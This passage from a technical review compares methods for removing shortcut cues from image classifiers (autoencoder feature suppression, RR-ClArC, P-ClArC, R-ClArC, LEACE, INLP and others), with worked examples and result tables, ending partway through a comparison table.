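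Nothing in the method depends on a cue having a location, but the bandage and Waterbirds results don't directly show that it works for a color cast or a brightness shift. A bandage has a location, and a Waterbirds background nearly does.

### Which layer, and how many features

Ahsan and colleagues always worked on the second-to-last layer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares all twelve layers of a version of CLIP, using autoencoders trained on each layer. The network classified images by matching them to captions, without training on the task. At each layer, the procedure zeroed the features whose average value on images with the cue exceeded their average on images without it by more than a threshold tuned on validation images.

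On CelebA, where the task was to recognize gender and the cue was blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers, the eighth and ninth. On Waterbirds it rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, at the third layer. Applying the same rule to the network's own neurons raised the CelebA figure by about one point at best and did not improve the Waterbirds figure, which supports the use of an autoencoder. A looser threshold, which let the other groups lose up to 4% of their accuracy, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

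The paper hypothesizes that diffuse features such as backgrounds separate best in early layers, before they mix with other features, and that localized features such as blond hair separate best in later layers. This agrees with what Boland and colleagues found for noise and small squares. The paper's own evidence is thin, since it comes from two datasets and differences of one or two points. With the looser threshold, the sixth layer was best for Waterbirds. The selection rule also compared images across classes, and water backgrounds usually appear with waterbirds in the Waterbirds training images, so some of the zeroed features may represent the birds.

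Suppressing one feature is rarely enough to correct a classifier. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features one at a time in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing a feature at the position where it was strongest had almost no effect, and suppressing it at every position lowered the classifier's evidence only slightly, if at all. The evidence was spread over many features and positions. A shortcut can be spread out in the same way, which may be why the successful corrections zero a group of features at once.

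The learned features also depend on chance. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization and the order of the data, and each learned a different set of features. Even so, suppressing a class's main feature affected the classes unevenly in much the same way each time. Someone who repeats such a correction should therefore expect to mute different features, and should compare the accuracies rather than the features.

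Another option is to edit the weights directly, without an autoencoder. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the weight matrices of CLIP's attention heads into components, then assigns concepts to each component without using any images. Setting the background-related components to zero significantly improved both overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and worked better than removing entire heads. The method requires someone to recognize the cue among the concepts. This seems feasible for a background or a color, but a message hidden in the last bits of the pixel values probably has no concept that anybody would think to look for.

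## Penalizing sensitivity along the artifact direction

P-ClArC changes a layer's activations so that the cue looks the same in every image. Dreyer and colleagues' Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead trains the later layers to stop responding to the cue, without changing the activations. It uses Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, but with a direction in place of the mask.

Split the network at layer l. The earlier layers turn an image into activations a, and the later layers turn a into a class score g(a). Training adds this term, multiplied by a strength λ, to the classification loss:

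L_RR = (∇_a g(a) · v)²

The gradient multiplied by v is the sensitivity along the artifact direction, so the penalty is zero when a small step in that direction leaves the score unchanged.

In the earlier example with real evidence e and cue c, the tilted score e + c has the gradient (1, 1), so its penalty is 1 when v = (0, 1). The correct score e has the gradient (1, 0) and a penalty of 0. P-ClArC holds c constant and keeps the classifier's weight on it, whereas RR-ClArC shrinks that weight, so the finished network needs no extra module. RR-ClArC also handles the case where the cue tracks both classes, in which projection without retraining failed. There, the score e + 2c − 2 starts with a penalty of 4, which falls to zero as the weight on c shrinks, and e alone still classifies the training images correctly.

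However, a gradient only measures how the score responds to small changes in the activations. A nonlinear score can still change when the cue shifts the activations far, even if its gradient along the artifact direction is zero at every training image.

### Several classes at once

A classifier with k classes has k scores. Dreyer and colleagues combine them using a vector m with one weight per class:

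L_RR = (∇_a [m · g(a)] · v)²

If every weight is 1, changes in the class scores can cancel out. Suppose a step along v raises the score of class A by 2 and lowers that of class B by 2. The sum of the scores doesn't change, so the penalty is zero even though the classifier depends heavily on the cue.

Dreyer and colleagues therefore draw each weight at random from −1 and 1 for every image. The two signs agree half of the time, which gives a penalty of 0, and differ the other half, which gives 4² = 16. The average is 8, which equals 2² + (−2)². In general, the penalty averaged over random signs is the sum of the squared sensitivities of the separate classes, and computing it for each image takes only one backward pass. In tests on VGG-16, random signs worked slightly better than weights of 1.

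### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

Like ClArC, RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to l because further training of those layers could move the cue away from v.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They applied the same squared-gradient penalty to DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, with all layers trainable. They computed the background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background. With this direction held fixed, worst-group accuracy rose, but the network gradually encoded the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect.

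They recomputed the direction during training. Doing this every 50 steps tracked the drift, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. In the main experiments, which recomputed it every 100 steps, the penalty and several variants reached between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. The background in a Waterbirds image can nearly be localized, so these results are evidence about directions that drift during training more than about color casts.

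Freezing the earlier layers is simpler, but it limits what the network can learn in place of the artifact, since the later layers can only use features that the frozen ones already compute. Dreyer and colleagues apply the penalty at the last convolutional layer, and little of the network comes after it. They call the choice of layer an open question and suggest that all layers could be unfrozen for a further round of training on clean data.

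### Training time

RR-ClArC's penalty needs an extra backward pass, but only from the output to layer l, while Ross and colleagues' penalty needs one all the way to the pixels. On VGG-16, RR-ClArC added about 20% to the training time and the pixel penalty about 73%, averaged over four datasets. RR-ClArC's overhead ranged from 2% on the X-rays to 67% on CelebA. The difference was much larger on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, where the pixel penalty made training on skin images take about 13 times as long and RR-ClArC added 2.5%. A-ClArC takes no longer than ordinary training.

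### The comparison on brightness and hidden bits

Dreyer and colleagues tested all of these methods on the two cues that cover the whole image. They brightened 20% of the X-rays from one age group (92 to 137 months) and hid the text message in 8% of the melanoma images (12.5% for ResNet-18). After the networks had learned the shortcut, they ran each correction for ten passes through the training data. They used the same pattern vectors for the three ClArC methods and chose the strength of each penalty using validation images.

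The cells show accuracy on the clean test set, then on the biased test set. For brightness:

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% / 49.8% | 75.1% / 46.3% | 78.2% / 44.3% |
| Pixel penalty (RRR) | 78.8% / 49.8% | 74.5% / 47.9% | 78.4% / 49.6% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 65.2% / 35.1% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 74.8% / 57.4% | 78.0% / 54.2% |
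| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% | 77.6% / 70.3% |

For the hidden message:

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% / 34.9% | 81.8% / 56.8% | 84.2% / 62.9% |
| Pixel penalty (RRR) | 76.7% / 42.8% | 78.7% / 61.1% | 83.1% / 68.7% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1% / 49.0% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% |
| A-ClArC | 75.2% / 49.5% | 77.1% / 65.0% | 77.7% / 72.8% |
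| RR-ClArC | 74.3% / 57.0% | 78.5% / 71.2% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in all six settings. For brightness on VGG-16, it led P-ClArC by only 0.3 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2. Its advantage is mostly reliability, because P-ClArC nearly matched it in that setting but severely reduced EfficientNet's clean accuracy on the hidden message.

The correction can also lower clean accuracy, which fell by 0, 4.0 and 0.6 points for brightness and by 1.9, 3.3 and 5.5 points for the hidden message. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such losses to useful concepts that partly share the cue's direction. Biased accuracy rises with λ up to a point and then falls, so choosing a strong penalty requires validation images on which to measure the drop.

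The pixel penalty used a mask over the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues tried strengths from 0.00005 to 10 million. For brightness on VGG-16, a strength of 0.05 did best on validation images, but the accuracies were the same as the uncorrected network's, so a stronger penalty evidently brought no benefit there. On the hidden message, the pixel penalty gained between 4 and 8 points, perhaps because the message changes pixel values only slightly and the penalty makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general.

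These scores show that the penalty works poorly with a full mask, but pixel gradients may still be useful for such cues. Brightening changes a pixel of value v by 76.5 − 0.3v, so one could compute its direction in pixel space and penalize the sensitivity along it, as in tangent propagation. The comparison did not include this method, which would be a fairer baseline for RR-ClArC on brightness.

### When the sensitivity is gone but the errors remain

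Dreyer and colleagues also measured the average size of the sensitivity along v on biased images. For the hidden message on VGG-16, RR-ClArC lowered it by 97%, but the network still scored 17 points lower on biased images than on clean ones. The measure is bound to improve after training because it uses the same vector as the penalty. The remaining errors suggest that the message also affects the output along directions that v doesn't capture.

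*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested RR-ClArC on chest X-rays with brightened images in one class. Accuracy on biased images rose from 53% to 82% on VGG-16 and from 44% to 79% on ResNet-50, with almost no change on clean images. On a vision transformer it rose only from 25% to 31%, although the measured sensitivity along the vector fell to zero. Fel and colleagues did get the method to work on a transformer, DINOv2, but they used a different cue and kept recomputing the direction.

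The quality of the vector matters a lot for some networks. Pahde and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on the brightened hand X-rays with five ways of estimating it. On VGG-16, biased accuracy was 50% without correction, 75% with pattern vectors, 70% with SVM weights and 55% with lasso weights. Pattern vectors also kept clean accuracy at 78%, while SVM weights lowered it to 69%. On EfficientNet-B0, only pattern vectors helped much, raising biased accuracy from 46% to 61% but lowering clean accuracy by 5 points. On ResNet-18, however, logistic regression did better than pattern vectors, with 74% against 67%. They suggest that other relevant signals may be correlated with the artifact direction in that network.

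For a color cue, the vector can be estimated without labeled training images. *Concept Distillation* (2023) does this by contrasting patches of color with random shapes, and applies a similar sensitivity loss to digits whose color gives away the class. In the biased network, the concept "red" got mixed up with "red zero" because zeros were always red. A separate teacher network kept the two concepts apart.

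### Correcting one class and sparing the others

Unlike the other ClArC methods, RR-ClArC can target a single class by setting that class's weight in m to 1 and all the others to 0.

Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet with a timestamp, a cue that does have a location. They added it to half of the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish, so the networks learned to associate timestamps with tench. But digits on a display are useful for recognizing a digital clock. To find the classes at risk, they inserted timestamps into images of all classes and picked the 20 whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "cash machine".

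A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's clean-image accuracy on those 20 classes. RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when it targeted only "tench", as did the pixel penalty, which can also target one class. When RR-ClArC targeted all classes, it lowered accuracy about as much as the other ClArC methods. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes. Its projection adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less of it than average.

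The formula doesn't depend on the cue's location, so the same choice of m could stop yellow from affecting one class's score without removing its effect on the lemon score. But the final prediction can depend on the cue even after one class is corrected, because the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If a timestamp still raises the score for "digital clock", a tench photograph with a timestamp may now be classified as a clock.

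### Finding the shortcut from its correlation with the label

RR-ClArC needs to know which images contain the cue. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do without these labels, and also without counterexamples, meaning training images in which the cue disagrees with the class. They work in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. An extra penalty with strength β encourages a disentangled space, in which each dimension controls one factor, such as color or slant. Training then repeats four steps:

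1. Encode a batch of images into latent vectors z.
2. For each dimension j, compute r_j, the absolute correlation between that dimension and the class label.
3. Add random noise in proportion to the correlation: z̄_j = z_j + α · r_j · ε_j, where ε_j is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Train the classifier f to label z̄ correctly and to give nearly the same scores for z and z̄.

For small noise, the change in a score is approximately α Σ_j r_j ε_j ∂f/∂z_j. The random numbers are independent, so the average of its square is

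α² Σ_j r_j² (∂f/∂z_j)²

This penalizes the gradient in each dimension, weighting the penalty by that dimension's squared correlation with the label. Pal and colleagues call it targeted Jacobian regularization, after the matrix of derivatives of all the scores. Classifying the noisy vectors adds another gradient term and a penalty on curvature. If r were 1 for a single dimension and 0 for the rest, the sum over classes would be RR-ClArC's penalty with random signs and v pointing along that dimension.

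On colored digits, the dimension that controlled color had a correlation of about 0.72, which gives it a weight of 0.52. A dimension with a correlation of 0.2 would get a weight of 0.04. The dataset is built as in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Training images whose color matches the label | Ordinary training, test accuracy | Pal and colleagues, test accuracy |
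|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% (no counterexamples) | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The last row supports the claim about counterexamples. But when color and label always agree, the shortcut can't be identified from the training data alone, so the method assumes that the dimension most correlated with the label is the spurious one. Colored digits suit this assumption unusually well, because the label noise makes shape a weaker predictor than color. If one dimension captured the real evidence cleanly, the method would suppress it the most. Fel and colleagues also trained without counterexamples, but they identified the shortcut using their 64 birds on paired backgrounds.

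Disentanglement is also essential. When β was small, color was spread over many dimensions and test accuracy fell to about 10%. Adding equal noise to every dimension didn't help either.

Results are mixed when the training photographs contain no counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA rose from 27.5% to 58.9%. On Waterbirds it rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%, which Pal and colleagues attribute to backgrounds being hard to disentangle from pixels. When they worked on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 instead, accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 87.3%. But those training sets contained counterexamples, and the researchers chose among versions of the network by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels.

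Their only test on stain color used Camelyon17, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from two others. Accuracy at the new hospitals was 83.3% with the method and 81.6% with ordinary training. The gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, so it is weak evidence that the method corrects for stain.

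## What remains and what is lost after a direction is removed

P-ClArC erases a direction from a layer's activations, and RR-ClArC trains the later layers to ignore it. Both aim to remove the cue, but "removed" can mean three different things:

- no linear classifier can detect the cue from the layer's activations;
- no classifier of any kind can detect it;
- the network's decision doesn't depend on it.

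RR-ClArC aims only to make the decision independent of the cue. It leaves the activations alone, so a classifier trained on them can still detect the cue, but this does no harm if the later layers give the cue no weight.

A cue that no linear classifier can detect can still affect the decision. Brightening an X-ray multiplies an edge filter's responses by 0.7. Suppose the filter's response is −10 or 10, equally often, on ordinary images, and −7 or 7 on brightened ones. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear classifier cannot detect the cue. But if a ReLU follows and sets the negative responses to zero, the averages become 5 and 3.5, and later layers can use the difference.

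If no classifier could detect the cue in a layer's activations, the model's decision would carry no information about the cue either, because the later layers are themselves a classifier of those activations. But when the cue is correlated with the class, removing it this completely rules out perfect accuracy. If one hospital's slides mostly show cancer, for example, perfect diagnoses would help identify the hospital, so they can't come from activations with no information about the hospital.

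### Equal averages

Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a cue is linearly undetectable exactly when the average activation vector is the same with and without it. "Linearly undetectable" means that no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

One half of the proof starts from equal average activations in the two groups. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its average score is also the same for both groups. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a group with that average can't raise the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. The definition concerns only the loss, so a threshold can still be useful. In the edge-filter example, every image with a response above 8 is ordinary.

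The difference between the two averages is the pattern vector, so a linear correction makes the cue undetectable in this sense only if it maps the pattern vector to zero. In the earlier example with a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, the classifier's weights are (1, −1) and the pattern vector is (1, 0). Projecting out the weight vector subtracts t/2 from a₁ and adds t/2 to a₂, so both still contain the artifact t, whereas projecting out the pattern vector removes it.

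LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear correction that equalizes the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For one yes-or-no cue, the formula reduces to

r(a) = a − h · [w · (a − μ)] / (w · h)

where h is the pattern vector, μ is the average activation vector, and w holds the weights that best predict the cue from the activations by least squares. It uses the classifier's weights to measure how much of the artifact an image contains, and the pattern vector to subtract that amount. The last column of the table assumes that n is 2 or −2 and that half of the images have the artifact.

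| Correction | Activations afterward | Difference between the averages | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (n + t, n) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Projection along the classifier's weights | (n + t/2, n + t/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 |
| Projection along the pattern vector | (0, n) | (0, 0) | 4.5 |
| LEACE | (n + 1/2, n) | (0, 0) | 0.25 |

Projection along the pattern vector also deletes the copy of n in a₁. This does no harm here because a₂ holds another copy, but in a real network the deleted part may contain evidence that the remaining activations don't fully duplicate. LEACE loses less, but it needs the covariance of all the activations. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, that matrix has about 10 billion entries, so LEACE is easier to use on a small layer or on channel averages.

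### Repeated projection

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the cue from the activations.
2. Project the activations along its weights, so that its score is the same for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the more common answer.

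In the example, the first round leaves (n + t/2, n + t/2). The next classifier can only use the direction (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so both the artifact and n are lost.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

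Later work needed far fewer projections. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between class averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model, by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the information detectable.

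Some researchers have also tried to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the removed information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains a nonlinear probe and projects each input along the probe's gradient, without reducing the number of dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations is impossible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

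### Probes that learn the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to detect a cue can also put weight on the real evidence, even when the cue alone would let it classify every example correctly. Removing a direction obtained from such a probe can therefore remove some of the real evidence along with the cue.

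Suppose a layer has one activation c for the cue and one activation m for the real evidence. The sign of c shows whether the cue is present. Four images have the activations (c, m) = (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only c detects the cue correctly in all four, and the nearest images are 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights c and m equally is also correct on all four, and every image is about 1.41 from its boundary. An SVM maximizes the distance to the nearest images, so it weights c and m equally.

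Projecting along (1, 1) then gives

(c, m) → ((c − m)/2, (m − c)/2)

A classifier that used only m needed no correction before the projection. Afterward, the activation it uses depends on the cue as strongly as on the evidence, and the images (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have identical activations.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the cue, so a good removal method should not have changed them. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the cue was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, and did so faster when the cue and the label agreed more often. When they agreed in 80% of examples, stopping as soon as accuracy began to fall still left the classifier more dependent on sentence length than it had been before the correction.

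They recommend this as a general test: a removal method should never turn a classifier that ignores the cue into one that uses it. They also propose a score for any corrected classifier f,

ψ(f) = | 1 − Acc(f) / Acc(f*) |

where both accuracies are on examples that break the correlation and f* is a classifier trained on data in which the cue never varies. A score of 0 means that f does as well as f* on those examples. Both the test and the score would work for ClArC on images.

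In the four-image example, the difference of averages points only along c, so a pattern vector would avoid the error. This works because the example is balanced, with m positive in half of the images on each side. When the cue is correlated with the class, a pattern vector computed from all images also points partly toward the evidence.

### Removing the cue overall or within each class

In the earlier example of such a tilt, the cue moves the activations by (1, 0) and belonging to class B moves them by (0, 2). This gives a pattern vector of (1, 1.92) over all images. Projecting out this vector leaves a coordinate proportional to 1.92a₁ − a₂, while projecting out the within-class direction (1, 0) leaves a₂.

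| Group | Share of its class | After removing the overall direction | After removing the within-class direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no cue | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| A, cue | 2% | 1.92 | 0 |
| B, no cue | 2% | −2 | 2 |
| B, cue | 98% | −0.08 | 2 |

After the overall direction is removed, the average is −0.04 both with and without the cue, as LEACE's theorem guarantees. But the cue still shifts every image by 1.92 within its class, and the two groups that make up 98% of the data become almost indistinguishable. Removing the within-class direction separates the classes perfectly. The cue can still be detected overall, but only because the class predicts it.

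He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Let q be the share of images in class B. For each class, let ρ be the share of images with the cue, μ the average activation vector, and k the covariance between activations and cue. Then

cov(a, t) = (1 − q) k_A + q k_B + q(1 − q)(ρ_B − ρ_A)(μ_B − μ_A)

If the cue is more common in one class and the classes have different averages, the last term isn't zero. The total can then be zero only if k_A or k_B is nonzero, which means a linear classifier can detect the cue within at least one class.

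The correction by He et al. applies LEACE to the within-class covariances. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, using the outputs of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs.

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each class |
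|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis, linear or nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE damaged the linear classifier for collapsed lungs much more than the within-class version did. The two hid the tube about equally well, though neither hid it from nonlinear classifiers. The study is about privacy, so it measures what someone could detect in the activations, not whether a classifier for collapsed lungs would use the tube. On 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of which were less strongly correlated, the within-class version had little advantage.

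Another proposal, SPLINCE, erases the overall direction but preserves the covariance between the activations and the class. He and colleagues point out that it has the same conflict, and in their tests it performed almost the same as LEACE after they retrained the linear classifier.

A classifier refitted after a cue is erased can depend on that cue again. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on these representations, the gap rose to 0.158, though gender was still linearly undetectable overall.

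For image correction, this supports computing the artifact direction within one class, as Anders and colleagues do. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar in 2020, training each INLP classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

### Collateral damage

Even a direction from a single class can overlap with real evidence, which makes P-ClArC's results vary greatly. Besides the collapse of EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy with the hidden message, Dreyer and colleagues report a failure to correct the collar shortcut on CelebA. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 56.6% on clean images and from 82.8% to 60.8% on images with collars. The same correction changed the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 by at most 0.3 points, so the damage depends on how a particular network encodes the cue.

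In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-18 trained on skin images. They found that clean images varied considerably along the direction for light reflections, contrary to P-ClArC's assumption. Clean images with pale skin or white patches had especially high values, and those features may matter for the diagnosis.

In a second test, Bareeva and colleagues used computer-rendered birds of two classes. They added a green box to a third of the images of one class and gave those images the other class's label. In ResNet-18, the direction for the box also responded to clean images of birds from that other class. P-ClArC therefore made the model misclassify many of these images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%.

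A poor estimate of the direction can also cause damage. When Bareeva and colleagues computed EfficientNet-B0's pattern vector for bandages from skin photographs that naturally contained them, the vector was almost perpendicular to the true shift, with a sample-wise alignment of −0.08. The alignment rose to 0.45 when they pasted bandages onto clean photographs and compared each edited photograph with its original. They used such pairs in all their corrections.

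### Correcting only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy, reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), applies the projection only to inputs that seem to need it:

1. Run the image through the network as usual.
2. Check a condition for each known artifact. The predicted class may be one that the artifact is known to favor, or an SVM may detect the artifact in the activations, or the rule may require both.
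3. If no condition is met, keep the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, project out the directions of the artifacts that met their conditions and run the later layers again.

When several artifacts need correcting, their directions form the columns of a matrix V, and the correction is

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where z is the average for images with none of these artifacts. The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ allows for directions that aren't perpendicular to each other.

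They corrected three artifacts in skin images: bandages, skin marker marks, and reflections. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy on clean images, and the second is the accuracy on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| P-ClArC on every image | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
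| R-ClArC, predicted class | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| R-ClArC, detected artifact | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

R-ClArC avoided most of the damage to clean images. With both conditions, it also kept ResNet-18's clean accuracy at 93.3% on rendered birds with ten artifacts, whereas correcting all ten in every image lowered that accuracy to 3.6%.

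A correction that rarely acts can easily preserve clean accuracy, so accuracy on images with the artifact matters as much. In the test with the green box, ResNet-18's accuracy on images with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0% when the SVM triggered the correction. For VGG-16 it fell from 27.3% to 3.0%, and for EfficientNet-B0 from 6.1% to 3.0%. P-ClArC also failed for these two networks when applied to every image. This suggests that the projection itself was inadequate, which a condition on when to apply it can't fix, though it can limit the harm.

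### When every image has the cue

The SVM condition depends on some images lacking the artifact, but every stained slide has a tint and every X-ray has some brightness. If the detector detects the cue in every image, R-ClArC becomes equivalent to P-ClArC and loses its advantage.

The detector could instead look for one hospital's tint and move those slides toward the other hospital's average. This works as long as the tints form two distinct groups. With a continuous cue such as brightness, two nearly identical X-rays could fall on either side of the detector's threshold. Only one would be corrected, and that alone could make their predictions differ.

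Limiting the correction to certain predicted classes still makes sense when every image has the cue, as long as the cue favors only some classes. If pink slides favor one diagnosis and purple slides the other, both predictions are suspect and the correction again applies to every image.

The tests included no color cast or brightness shift, so the closest evidence on cues with no location is the test set in which every skin image has a reflection, though a reflection does have a location. For VGG-16, applying P-ClArC to every image reached 56.8%, better than any reactive version. R-ClArC conditioned on the SVM reached only 27.6%. The SVM had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but it probably missed many of the added reflections. For the other two networks, R-ClArC conditioned on the predicted class did best.

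### Fixing one shortcut can expose another

Real datasets often contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. Their UrbanCars benchmark has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears alongside the car.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. Suppose the real evidence agrees with the label in a share p of the training images, and each shortcut j agrees in a share ρ_j, independently of the others given the label. The ideal logistic classifier then adds log(p/(1 − p)) for the evidence. For each shortcut, it adds log(ρ_j/(1 − ρ_j)) if the shortcut points to the right label and subtracts it otherwise. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

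For example, suppose the evidence agrees with the label in 90% of images, and a color tint and a background each agree with it in 95%. The evidence contributes 2.20 and each shortcut 2.94. The table shows the totals for images where the evidence is correct.

| Tint | Background | No correction | Tint randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
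| agrees | misleads | 2.20 | −0.75, wrong | 2.20 |
| misleads | agrees | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| misleads | misleads | −3.69, wrong | −0.75, wrong | 2.20 |

Randomizing the tint makes the classifier fail on images where only the background is misleading, which it used to classify correctly. The background's contribution hasn't changed, but the tint no longer cancels it. Someone who tests the two shortcuts separately would wrongly conclude that reliance on the background has grown.

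The worst total rises from −3.69 to −0.75, and Alavi proves that correcting an additional shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. It is not always necessary to correct them all. If the evidence agreed with the label in 97% of images, it would contribute 3.48, enough to outweigh either shortcut alone.

In simulations of the model, a group's accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. The effect was weaker when only half of the training images had randomized shortcuts, because the classifier kept some weight on the corrected shortcuts. Alavi also trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, including a color tint and a faint grating, neither of which has a specific location in the image. The deep networks followed the predicted pattern, including the accuracy losses in particular groups.

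In a deep network, removing one shortcut can also strengthen another, which can't happen in the ideal logistic classifier. For example, training on stylized photographs removed ResNet-18's frequency shortcut for zebras but strengthened the one for Siamese cats.

Bareeva and colleagues advise against retraining partly because it could strengthen unlabeled shortcuts. Projection without retraining leaves the later layers' weights unchanged, but it can still cause the losses in Alavi's table. Once projection removes the tint's contribution from the total, the background's contribution can then determine the outcome.

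## How the corrections compare on color casts and brightness

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from the papers that introduced them, but Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same biased networks. Their test cues included a real color cast and background brightness. Neither invented the ClArC methods, but both have co-written papers on a rival correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation.

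### Five corrections applied to the same networks

For each test on stain color and brightness, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on 800 images. They then tried to repair that network with each of these methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
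- P-ClArC projects out the artifact direction, and here also retrains the later layers.
- RR-ClArC retrains the later layers with a penalty on sensitivity along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each image until the network changes its answer, and adds the altered image to the training set under its old label if a teacher finds that the true class hasn't changed.

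The first four methods received the true cue labels. CFKD needs no cue labels, but its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, used in place of a human expert.

The stain-color and brightness datasets each had the same two versions that Delzer and Bender used to test SpRAy. In the symmetric version, each class mostly has its own value of the cue, which leaves two minority groups of 8 training images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue is nearly constant in one class and evenly split in the other, which leaves one minority group of 8. The test sets had 1,700 images per group for stain color and 400 per group for brightness. Each table cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

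| Correction | Stain color, symmetric | Stain color, asymmetric | Brightness, symmetric | Brightness, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% | 51.1% / 1.8% | 68.1% / 12.0% |
| DFR | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% | 52.1% / 4.8% | 73.9% / 50.0% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% | 61.3% / 50.3% | 77.1% / 58.8% |
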